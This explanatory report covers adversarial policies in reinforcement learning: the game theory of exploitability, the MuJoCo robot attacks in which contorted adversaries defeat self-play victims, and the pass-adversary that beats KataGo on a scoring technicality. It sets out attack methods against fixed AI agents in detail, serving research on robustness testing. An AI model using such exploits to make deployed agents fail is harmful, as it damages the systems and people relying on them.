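# Adversarial policies against strong fixed agents, and what they show about weaknesses that only some partners expose

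## What is an adversarial policy, and when is a weakness partner-specific?

An adversarial policy is a learned way of acting whose only purpose is to make one particular other agent do badly, through moves that any participant may make. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (an *agent*) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, simulated robots, negotiation, driving and automated trading, and in most of these the agent shares its surroundings with other agents. In this report, a *partner* is any of these other agents, whether an opponent, a teammate or the other party to a trade.

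Developers mostly judge an agent by its average results, or by matches against the strongest partners they can find. An agent can pass both tests and still fail badly against a partner nobody tried. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such partners against simulated humanoid robots. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained one that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program. In this research, the agent under attack is called the *victim*, and the agent that trains against it is called the *adversary*.

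### Policies, games and exploitability

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every situation, the probability of each available action. The usual model of several agents acting together is the *Markov game*, or stochastic game, which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace back to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. With two players, an adversary $\alpha$ and a victim $\nu$, it runs like this. The world is in some state $s$. Both players observe $s$ and choose actions $a_\alpha$ and $a_\nu$. The world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$, each player collects a reward, and the cycle starts again. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions, whatever route led there. (Games with alternating turns fit too, if the waiting player's only action is to wait.)

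A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain always equals the other's loss, $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$. Go is zero-sum, and so is rock-paper-scissors.

The victim's expected total reward when its policy $\pi_\nu$ meets the adversary's policy $\pi_\alpha$ is $u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$. A *best response* to $\pi_\nu$ is a policy that gets the highest expected reward against it; in a zero-sum game, that policy minimizes $u_\nu$. Two policies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the victim the same expected reward, called the *value* of the game, $v_\nu$. A victim that follows an equilibrium policy can expect at least $v_\nu$ against any opponent.

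*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. In the form that Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give it, the exploitability of the victim is

$$\mathrm{ex}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} \bigl( v_\nu - u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \bigr).$$

An exploitability of zero means that no opponent, however well informed, can hold the victim's expected payoff below the value of the game. Published figures are not always comparable because conventions differ slightly. For example, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfall over both seats.

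The common way to look for a policy with low exploitability is *self-play*, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. (Some authors use the word more loosely, for any training in which all the players run the same learning algorithm.) The hope is that an agent that repeatedly encounters its own weaknesses will learn to fix them. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, as Wang and colleagues point out, but self-play with large neural networks is not guaranteed to.

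### A player with a hidden bad partner

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

| Partner | Victim wins | Victim loses | Victim's average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 30% (with paper) | 30% (with scissors) | 0 |
| Always scissors | 40% (with rock) | 30% (with paper) | +0.1 |
| Each throw a third of the time | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
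| Always paper | 30% (with scissors) | 40% (with rock) | −0.1 |

The value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium policy throws each hand a third of the time. Always-paper is the best response to this victim, so the victim's exploitability is 0.1. Suppose the tester has only the partners in the top three rows. On average, the victim loses to none of them and comes out slightly ahead overall. A million more games against the same three would not reveal the weakness. The tester needs the fourth partner, and even then needs roughly 280 games before a loss of 0.1 per game is two standard errors from zero.

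Always-paper is also a very bad player, since it loses every game to always-scissors. But always-paper beats the victim, and the victim beats always-scissors. This cycle is an example of *non-transitivity*. Where it occurs, you can't predict who beats whom by ranking the players from best to worst.

The toy example is limited, though, because its weakness is quite common, even if one badly chosen test set doesn't reveal it. Against an arbitrary partner, the victim gains 0.1 times the partner's scissors rate minus its paper rate, so it loses to every partner that plays paper more often than scissors, which is half of all possible partners.

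In a less artificial example, *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) assembled 43 programs, most of them hand-written, from two tournaments of the early 2000s. The programs play matches of 1,000 throws and try to predict each other. Lanctot and colleagues gave each program two scores: its average result against a random member of the population, and the most that any single member takes from it. PhasenBott wins by 232 points on average, which is better than most of the top ten, yet one member of the population beats it by 112. They then trained eight learning agents against each program separately and recorded the most damage any of them did. On average, the most damaging opponent in the population did only about 75% as much harm as the most damaging trained agent, so even 43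 varied opponents understated the worst case.

Both scores are necessary, because exploitability alone cannot distinguish a good player that does badly against only one partner from a player that is bad at everything. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with a single losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the exploit.

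### Why freezing the victim leaves an ordinary learning problem

When two agents learn at the same time, each one's environment changes as the other improves. This causes much of the difficulty of multi-agent learning. An attacker can avoid this problem by holding the victim's policy fixed. Gleave and colleagues explain what follows from this in three steps.

Start with the two-player rule $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$. To the adversary, the unknown quantity in it is $a_\nu$, the victim's move. But a frozen victim chooses that move with probabilities $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$ that depend on the state and never change. The adversary can therefore treat the victim as one more piece of the machinery of the world, like gravity or a loaded die. Averaging over the victim's possible moves gives a rule with only the adversary's action left in it:

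$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

The same averaging works on the reward:

$$R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)\, R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s').$$

What remains is a *Markov decision process*, the standard one-agent problem of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, a transition rule and a reward. The attacker looks for the policy that maximises

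$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R'_\alpha(s_t, a_{\alpha,t})\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The optimal policy in this one-agent problem is, by construction, a best response to the victim in the original game.

In the rock-paper-scissors case, the reduction leaves the adversary with three moves whose average rewards are fixed: 0 for rock, 0.1 for paper and −0.1 for scissors. Any learner that tries each move often enough will settle on paper, without learning why the victim plays rock more often.

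In a large game the attacker cannot write down $T_\alpha$, because it does not know the victim's probabilities. It can still train by reinforcement learning, using samples it collects by taking an action, letting the victim move, and observing the new state and reward. Ordinary algorithms therefore apply unchanged. They only approximate the best response, so the damage a trained adversary does is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

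The bound is looser in some cases than in others. Timbers and colleagues checked their learned responses in games where the exact value was available. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, their neural-network attacker recovered 86% of the exact value against a player who acts at random. In a much larger poker game, it recovered 99% against a random player but only 69% against one who always calls, even though always calling is a simple strategy.

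Albrecht and colleagues describe the same procedure as a check for equilibrium, which trains a best response to the other agents' fixed policies and tests whether it does better than the existing policy. In a zero-sum game, if an adversary holds the victim below the value of the game, the victim's policy is not part of any Nash equilibrium. Failing to do so doesn't prove the opposite, because the adversary may just have been trained badly.

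### Acting in the world and tampering with the view

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents corrupt what the agent perceives. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this with a function $f$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false reading $f(s)$. The victim chooses its action from $\pi_\nu(a \mid f(s))$, but the next state still depends on $s$. In the paper's example, a car with an error in its satellite position plans a sensible route from the wrong place and drives into a wall. To limit the attacker, the model restricts $f(s)$ to a set of states near $s$. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) likewise lets the attacker shift each observation within a small fixed budget but not change the underlying state.

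Freezing the victim reduces this attack to a single-agent problem too. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) writes it as a Markov decision process in which the attacker's action is the false state itself. The two attacks differ in which actions they permit. An adversary in Go can place a stone or pass. Gleave and colleagues give everyday examples. A pedestrian can step into the road and so change what a self-driving car's camera records, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can send orders that appear in a rival's market feed, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders.

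The victim of an adversarial policy may have perfectly accurate information, so better sensors or a tamper-proof data feed would not help. Mathematical guarantees about false readings don't carry over either. Zhang and colleagues prove that a false reading can reduce the victim's performance only by a limited amount if the victim's action probabilities barely change between neighbouring states. But an adversarial policy can steer the game beyond neighbouring states, into a real state quite unlike anything in the victim's training.

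### What the attacker may inspect, and why the victim holds still

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* assumes *white-box* access, where the attacker has the network's weights and can compute directly which change to an input would do the most harm. Gleave and colleagues allow only *black-box* access, where the attacker can sample the victim's actions without limit but sees neither its weights nor its internal activations. Wang and colleagues use *gray-box* access, which is between the two. The attacker can run the victim's network on any input but cannot read its weights. Because those inputs can include positions that no game has reached, an adversary that plans ahead can check how the victim would probably reply at each branch of its search.

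*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the requirement as even weaker, with no need for the victim's observations, actions or rewards. This is a fair description of the learning algorithm's inputs, but something must still produce the victim's moves during training, so the attacker needs either the victim or a good stand-in.

Gleave and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume a victim that never changes, since developers commonly deploy a trained network with fixed weights. In safety-critical systems, they validate a model and then freeze it so that later training cannot introduce new faults, which also gives an attacker a fixed target. Wang and colleagues add that anyone who can run a copy of the program, because it is open-source or on sale, can attack that copy for as long as they like. The copy stays frozen even if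 the owner later updates the original, though the attack then has to work against the updated version.

The assumption fits badly when the victim learns during the interaction, as people do. It still allows a frozen policy to randomise, and the policy can also carry memory from one moment to the next, as several of the robot victims did. If the victim has memory, the state in the equations has to include it. The adversary cannot see that memory, so the learning problem gets harder, but it is still a problem for one agent.

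### Two meanings of "partner-specific"

"Partner-specific" can describe a victim that does well against nearly everyone but fails against a few, or an adversary that beats only that victim. The two are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. The first sense matters for an agent about to meet strangers, so a *partner-specific vulnerability* here means a weakness in the victim that only a few partners expose. Whether the adversary also beats other agents has to be tested case by case.

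Some old poker results make the independence plain. Johanson and colleagues computed approximate best responses to seven programs for two-player Texas hold'em. They then played all seven responses, plus a near-equilibrium program called CFR5, against the seven original programs and CFR5. Counting wins in their results for three of the victims gives this:

| Victim | How many of the eight players beat it | How many of the eight opponents its own best response beats |
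|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2 | 1 |
| PsOpti6 | 5 | 1 |
| S2298 | 2 | 4 |

A60's weakness is partner-specific in both senses. Only CFR5 and A60's own best response beat it, and the best response wins 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand from it, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750. PsOpti6's best response beats no other program, but PsOpti6 loses to most of the field, so its weakness can be discovered without a specially trained adversary. Few players beat S2298, but its best response also beats three other programs, each by a wider margin than it beats S2298. Two of those three are closely related to S2298 and built by the same equilibrium method, and similar programs may well share weaknesses.

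The counts in the middle column depend heavily on which players are included. Seven of the eight specialize against a particular opponent, and Johanson and colleagues found such specialists brittle against everyone else, so a victim that holds up against most of them has passed only a weak test. Any claim that an agent fails against "few" partners is relative to some population of partners and can change with a different one.

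An adversary might beat the victim simply because it is the better player, in which case its wins are little evidence of a peculiar flaw. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues look for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. An adversary that passes this test cannot owe its wins to general skill, but it may still beat other strong agents that have the same flaw.

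## How did adversarial policies beat simulated robots trained by self-play?

Gleave and colleagues used victim robots that Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had trained at OpenAI for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* and released to the public. Gleave told Filan (2020) in a podcast interview that this way nobody could blame the results on poor training by his own team.

The robots are jointed bodies without cameras in MuJoCo, a program that simulates physics. At each time step, a robot receives a list of numbers giving the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. It then outputs a force for each joint it can drive. An opponent that isn't touching the victim can therefore affect it only through the numbers for the opponent's joint positions, which are a small part of the list.

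### The games and the victims

| Game | What the victim has to do | When the adversary wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Run across a finish line | The runner does not cross | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | Kick a ball between two posts | No goal, and the goalie has stayed in its area | 3 |
| Sumo Humans | Outlast the opponent on a round arena | The victim has fallen and the adversary is still up | 3 |
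| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | The same | 4 |

The victims trained for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. A win was worth +1,000 and a loss −1,000, but a robot that moves at random almost never wins. So Bansal and colleagues began with small rewards at every step for behavior such as standing up and moving forward, and gradually removed them over roughly the first tenth of training. They also found that if each robot always faced the newest version of its opponent, one side got ahead early and the other never recovered. Facing randomly chosen older versions worked better. The trained robots could duck under a raised arm, feint before a kick and hold a fighting stance.

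Bansal and colleagues already knew that such robots can adapt too closely to their partners. After very long training, a robot could do well against its usual kind of opponent but worse against one from a separate training run. To counter this, they trained several robots in a pool, which helped the humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to the ants.

Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker that stopped the runner +1,000 if it was standing at the end and nothing if it was on the ground. A goalie that kept the ball out earned an extra 500 for touching it and another 500 for staying on its feet. They added the goalie's bonuses to make the defending look more realistic. As a result of this scoring, runners and kickers probably seldom met an opponent that lay down deliberately, at least after the early training in which agents often fell over. Gleave and colleagues count the blocker as the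 winner whenever the runner fails to cross, whether or not the blocker is upright. This removes the adversary's reward for standing, but it doesn't change what counts as failure for the victim, since a runner that never reached the line also scored −1,000 under the old rules.

### How the adversary learned

Both teams used *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy plays a batch of games, and PPO then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. It is roughly the reward that followed the action minus the reward that a second network had predicted from that situation.

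The difficulty is how far to move. A batch of games is evidence about the policy that played them, and the more the policy changes, the less that evidence applies. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one,

$$l_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

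$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\bigl(l_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(l_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\bigr)\right].$$

The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and both teams set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose the old policy took some action 10% of the time and the action has a positive advantage. Making it more likely raises $L$ until the probability reaches 12%, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability pays until it reaches 8%. The algorithm then throws the batch away and plays a new one. (Joint forces vary continuously, so the real ratio compares probability densities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

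The adversary began as a random network and trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims, in about 1,220 batches of 16,384 steps each. Training one adversary took around eight hours on four processor cores. The total computation was larger because Gleave and colleagues searched through 100 combinations of settings and then, for each victim, trained five adversaries from different random starts and kept the best. Keeping the best is fair when the aim is to find a victim's worst case, but a single run would probably not do as well.

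The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Gleave told Filan that this had looked hopeless, because a random agent hardly ever beats a competent one and so has almost nothing to learn from. A co-author, Michael Dennis, kept trying until it worked. The published attacks always made the adversary a blocker or a goalie, which probably helped because those roles win by default when the opponent fails. Early on, the team also tried attacking the goalie, but they prioritized the version that was working better. An adversarial kicker would have to disable the goalie and then still get up and score, and Gleave suspects that such a policy exists but is much harder to find.

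When the team started with one of the victim's own competent self-play opponents and trained it further against the frozen victim, the opponent did not improve. Gleave interprets this to mean that self-play had reached a local equilibrium, where no small change to a normal opponent does better against this victim, though a completely different way of behaving does.

### What happened in each game

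In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker stops the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary stops it in 86%. The adversary never stands up. It falls over and holds its limbs in contorted positions, and the runner usually fails to reach the line even though the adversary does not touch it.

The adversarial goalie in Kick and Defend also spends the game wriggling on the ground, without trying to block the ball. The kicker often fails to make the kick and sometimes falls over. In the pairing Gleave and colleagues use as an illustration, the adversary wins 93% of games. A normal goalie already wins 80%, so the gain is much smaller than the drop in the runner's win rate.

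In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary can't win by lying down. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim falls over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary wins only about 63% and 44% of games, and normal opponents win more often (71% against the first of these). It is still odd that a wrestler that doesn't try to knock anyone down does nearly as well as wrestlers trained to do it.

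The sumo figures, however, depend on a rule change. Under the original rules, a match is a draw if a robot falls before its opponent has touched it. Gleave and colleagues instead give the win to the robot left standing, so attacks without contact can count. The change is defensible because Bansal and colleagues penalized both wrestlers 1,000 points for a draw, which made an untouched fall as bad for the victim as a defeat. But the new rule makes the adversary's win rate higher than it would be under the original rules.

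How much higher can be estimated from a later replication. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, ran the same attack as a yardstick for a method of their own. They remark that a sumo victim can easily get a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent, which fits the original rule. Their results, over 1,000 games each, were these:

| Game | Normal opponent wins | Normal opponent draws | Adversary wins | Adversary draws |
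|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 1% | 48% | 1% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 0% | 22% | 39% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 17% | 10% | 31% |

In Sumo Humans, the adversary's wins and draws add up to 61%, within the range Gleave and colleagues report, as expected if most of the draws are untouched falls. In the two games without a draw problem, the attack again does better than the normal opponent, but its margin in You Shall Not Pass is 18 points, compared with 39 in the original experiment. The normal opponents' scores also differ (28% for the goalie against 80%), so the two teams probably paired or scored the robots differently. The direction of the effect looks reliable outside Sumo Ants, but the 86% looks more like the top of a range than a typical value.

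### Is the adversary just unfamiliar?

A runner might fail against an opponent writhing on the floor simply because the behavior is new to it. To test this, Gleave and colleagues matched the victims against one opponent that moves at random and another that exerts no force and goes limp. Neither behaves like a trained opponent, and Gleave says the random one looks much like the adversary to a human.

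In You Shall Not Pass, these opponents win less than 1% of games. The runner easily gets past one collapsed opponent but loses to another, so in this game the particular postures matter, and novelty can't explain the losses.

The same test gives weaker evidence in other games. In Kick and Defend, the random and limp goalies win between 30% and 50% of games. The kicker may miss an open goal that often, or the goalies' strange behavior may disrupt it. Either way, a good part of the adversary's 93% win rate requires no special skill at disrupting the kicker. In Sumo Humans, the random and limp opponents again win less than 1% of games, but that is not very informative, because a humanoid that isn't actively balancing falls down and loses the match.

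### Taking away the victim's view of the adversary

In the most convincing experiment, Gleave and colleagues left the victim's network unchanged but replaced the numbers for the opponent's joints in its input with fixed values typical of the start of a game. This *masked* victim acts as if its opponent were always in the starting position.

| Share of games the blocker wins in You Shall Not Pass | Runner sees the blocker | Masked runner |
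|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner can't see its opponent, so it does badly against a normal blocker, but it wins 99% of games against the adversary. Hiding the adversary's joint positions would not have helped if the adversary had been tripping the runner or lying in its path, so the harm must come from how the runner's network responds to those positions. The pattern is clearest in this game, and the others show a similar trend.

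The trained runner can't ignore an opponent's posture when that information is unhelpful, because its responses to posture are fixed in its weights. Extra information should never hurt an ideal reasoner, which can ignore whatever doesn't help, a result that Gleave and colleagues trace to the statistician I. J. Good. The runner's responses were useful during self-play, which is why it does much worse against a normal blocker when its view of the opponent is masked. Permanent masking is therefore a poor defence. The team also tried retraining victims against the adversary, with mixed results.

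The table also shows that the adversary does better than the normal blocker against the normal runner but far worse against the masked runner, so it is not simply a better blocker. (The two cannot play each other, since both are blockers.) In a talk on the work, Gleave and colleagues present the results as a cycle of four: the masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. The normal runner beats the normal blocker in only 52% or 53% of games, but the table's comparison of the two blockers doesn't depend on that result.

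### Does it matter how much of the view the adversary controls?

Image classifiers are easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. Gleave and colleagues similarly expected a policy to be easier to beat when its opponent controls more of the numbers it observes. A policy observes 24 numbers for the joint positions of a humanoid opponent and 15 for those of an ant. In the same sumo task, the adversaries won between 44% and 87% of games against humanoids and at most 12% against ants.

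That fits the hypothesis, but the two bodies also differ in many other ways. Gleave pointed out to Filan that an ant has four legs and a low centre of mass and stays up under any steady force, while a humanoid has to keep balancing. A confused ant may therefore just stand there when a confused humanoid would fall over. Filan suggested separating the two explanations by setting an adversarial ant against a humanoid victim. Gleave agreed that this would be worth trying, but OpenAI had released no robots trained for such a match.

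Draws further complicate the comparison. In the rerun by Bui and colleagues, the ant adversary drew three times as often as it won, and stronger attacks since then have won only 2% or 3% of ant games while drawing nearly 80%. The original scoring penalizes the victim as much for a draw as for a loss. By that measure, the ants are not especially safe, and the low win rate in the first experiment reflects how ant matches end at least as much as it reflects the number of joints.

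The rules of the game also seem to matter. Among the games where the adversary controls a humanoid body, it does best where it is allowed to lie on the ground and worst where it has to stay standing.

### What the victim's network does

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the *activations* of the victims' networks, the internal numbers computed on the way from observation to action. They took 128 of these at each of 20,000 time steps against one normal opponent and modeled the typical values with a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a combination of overlapping bell-shaped distributions. They then used the model to calculate how probable the victims' activations were against other opponents.

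The adversary produced the least probable activations in the victim, and the random opponent produced slightly more probable ones. Activations from other normal opponents were almost as probable as fresh data from the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unusual as those from the random opponent. In a two-dimensional map of one Kick and Defend victim's activations, those produced by the adversary were also the most scattered.

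The adversary pushes the victim's network into unusual states. A random opponent does this almost as much by the same measure, yet it hardly ever wins in You Shall Not Pass, so unusual states can't be the whole cause of the victim's losses. Gleave and colleagues suggest using the model as an alarm that would switch the victim to a more cautious policy. In Sumo Humans, normal opponents would presumably set off that alarm.

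None of this explains how the adversary's postures affect the runner or the kicker. Gleave told Filan his best guess was that self-play teaches a robot to use any cue that helps against its usual opponent. A kicker might learn that the way a goalie leans predicts where it will dive, and adjust its step slightly. An adversary that twists its limbs far beyond any normal lean would then trigger a much larger adjustment, large enough to throw the kicker off balance. The guess is consistent with the masking result, but Gleave said nobody on the team had tested it directly.

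### How good were the victims?

These robots were the state of the art for their kind in 2017, and their makers had tested them with some care. Bansal and colleagues exposed a humanoid trained at sumo to wind. Under the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 out of 500 time steps, compared with 179 for a robot that had only learned to walk. But they set the opponent's part of the observation to zero, so the test could not have revealed a weakness that depends on what the robot observes of its opponent.

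The robots were still poor athletes by human standards. Wang and colleagues call them subhuman, and add that in these games an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A two-legged body in a physics simulator is always close to falling, so a slight error can topple it. The talk by Gleave and colleagues lists other limits: one family of games, victims trained only by self-play, and an unusually direct path from the adversary's movements to the victim's input. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, nevertheless drew a practical lesson for testing. The victims did well on average against both normal and random opponents, and a person looking for their worst case would probably not have thought to try an opponent that lies down.

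At the end of 2020, it was still unknown whether a very strong agent would fail in the same way. Gleave told Filan that a neural network playing without search would probably be exploitable even at the level of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten top human Go players. Gleave expected a program that also searches ahead to be much harder to beat, because the adversary would have to keep it fooled even after it had looked at the consequences of its mistake.

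## How did an adversary that loses to amateurs beat KataGo?

Two years after that interview, Wang and colleagues, including Gleave, tested his expectation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit because it plays far above human strength and because Go players are always trying to beat each other, which should make a program's average results a good guide to its worst ones.

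Two adversarial strategies beat KataGo. One ends the game early and wins on a scoring technicality, but it stops working once KataGo searches even a little. The other captures a large ring of stones, and it won most of its games even when KataGo searched ten million positions before every move.

### The rules of Go that matter here

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 × 19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group, however large, and takes it off the board.

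A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under *area scoring*, each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only their stones enclose. White, who moves second, gets a bonus, which was 6.5 points in these experiments.

Human players seldom capture every stone they could before ending a game. If a few black stones sit inside White's territory with no hope of survival, both players agree that they are dead and remove them before counting. John Tromp and Bill Taylor's compact rules, in *The game of Go*, allow such an agreement only as a practical shortcut. Without it, every stone left on the board counts as alive. One stray black stone can then stop White from scoring a large area, because the empty points around it touch both colours and count for neither.

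### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, and the *value network* estimates the chance of winning from the current position. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy network to a human player's intuition about which moves look good. KataGo combines the policy network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which reads ahead.

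The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree. At each position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, it follows the move $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, \hat\pi(x)[c]\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over the positions already examined after move $c$, $\hat\pi(x)[c]$ is the policy network's probability for that move, $S$ counts the positions examined from a given point onward, and $\alpha$ is a constant. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same kind of formula to pick the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the walk leaves the known tree, the value network estimates the new position's value, the search adds the position to the tree, and the next walk begins. Each walk is one *visit*. At the end, KataGo favours the move with the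 most visits.

If $\alpha = 1$ and $S(x) = 4{,}097$, the square root in the bonus is 64. A move with a policy probability of 0.3 then has a bonus of 19.2 before its first visit and about 0.02 after a thousand visits. A move with a probability of 0.001 starts at 0.064, so the search gets to it late. Even then, the search can misjudge the move, because averaging many wrong value estimates gives another wrong estimate. The search corrects the error only when the tree reaches positions that the network judges properly, or the end of the game.

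KataGo trains by self-play. The policy network learns to imitate the moves the search prefers, and the value network learns to predict who wins. Better networks improve the search, which gives the policy network better moves to imitate.

Without search, KataGo plays directly from its policy network. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is then about as strong as a top-100 European player, and that with 128 visits or more it is stronger than any human. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 rating points above the world's top player, which means it should win about 97% of games against that player. They reached the higher figures by chaining results between programs, which assumes that strength is transitive. That assumption seems reasonable for ordinary opponents, but it doesn't hold for the adversary, which beats KataGo and loses to amateurs.

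### Training against a frozen copy

The adversary starts as a random network that is much smaller than KataGo's and needs about one forty-eighth of the computation to evaluate a position. It plays every training game against a frozen KataGo. It learns only from positions where it was the one to move, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

Wang and colleagues could not start from KataGo's weights, because they had given themselves only gray-box access. They also wanted the adversary to explore, and a copy of KataGo might just have become a slightly better Go player. But a randomly initialized network loses nearly every game to a strong one, the same problem that had made the robot attack look hopeless. Part of the solution came from KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict, for example, which player will own each point at the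 end of the game, and lost games are as useful for this as won ones.

The rest came from a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early one and move to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Later victims could also use more search.

The tree search needed a change too. In self-play, a program can assume that its opponent will choose moves as it would itself. Against KataGo that assumption would be wrong, so at the victim's turns the adversary's search asks the victim's policy network for a reply and samples from the answer:

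$$c \sim \pi^{v}(x).$$

At its own turns, the adversary uses the formula above, with averages that leave out unfinished positions where KataGo is to move. It therefore plans around the reply KataGo would probably give, whether or not that reply is good. An ordinary search would reject a trap with an obvious escape, because it models the opponent as taking the escape. This search keeps the trap if KataGo's network is unlikely to choose the escape.

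The model of the victim is imperfect because it represents KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns. This version predicts KataGo better, but it multiplies the computation by the number of victim visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move takes around 2.5 million evaluations. They trained with the first model, which needs less computation.

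### Winning by passing

The first adversary to succeed, the *pass-adversary*, trained only against victims without search. Its curriculum began with a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and ended with the strongest network, which Wang and colleagues call Latest. Against Latest without search, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%). Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, at most 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881 days by the same measure.

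The adversary wins by securing one corner, leaving the rest of the board to KataGo, and scattering some weak stones through KataGo's area. It then passes. KataGo, which holds far more of the board, also passes, and this ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, but KataGo scores its stones and little of the empty space around them, because the adversary's scattered stones have made that space neutral.

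In a sample of 250 games, Latest passed and lost in 247, and it won the three in which it played on. After its final stone, its value network always gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning and predicted a margin of about 135 points. It then passed and lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's own value network, which had a similar design, estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, and the true figure was 98.8%. So a network of this kind can learn to judge these positions, although KataGo's had not.

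Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. Under any rules that people use, the players would agree to remove the stray stones, and KataGo would win by a huge margin. In an online discussion of the result, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo deserved congratulations for playing the game its human users care about.

KataGo had trained under the rules it lost under, which weakens the objection that a mismatch of rules explains its defeat. Wang and colleagues used computer rules that KataGo had played in training at least as often as any other configuration, and its network receives the current rules as input. They also turned off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to people. KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules automatically removes some dead stones, but only where the surrounding group could survive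 even if its owner passed forever, which was not the case in these games. A commenter who had blamed a mismatch of rules withdrew the claim after checking that definition.

I would not, however, call the result a defeat of KataGo as people normally use it.

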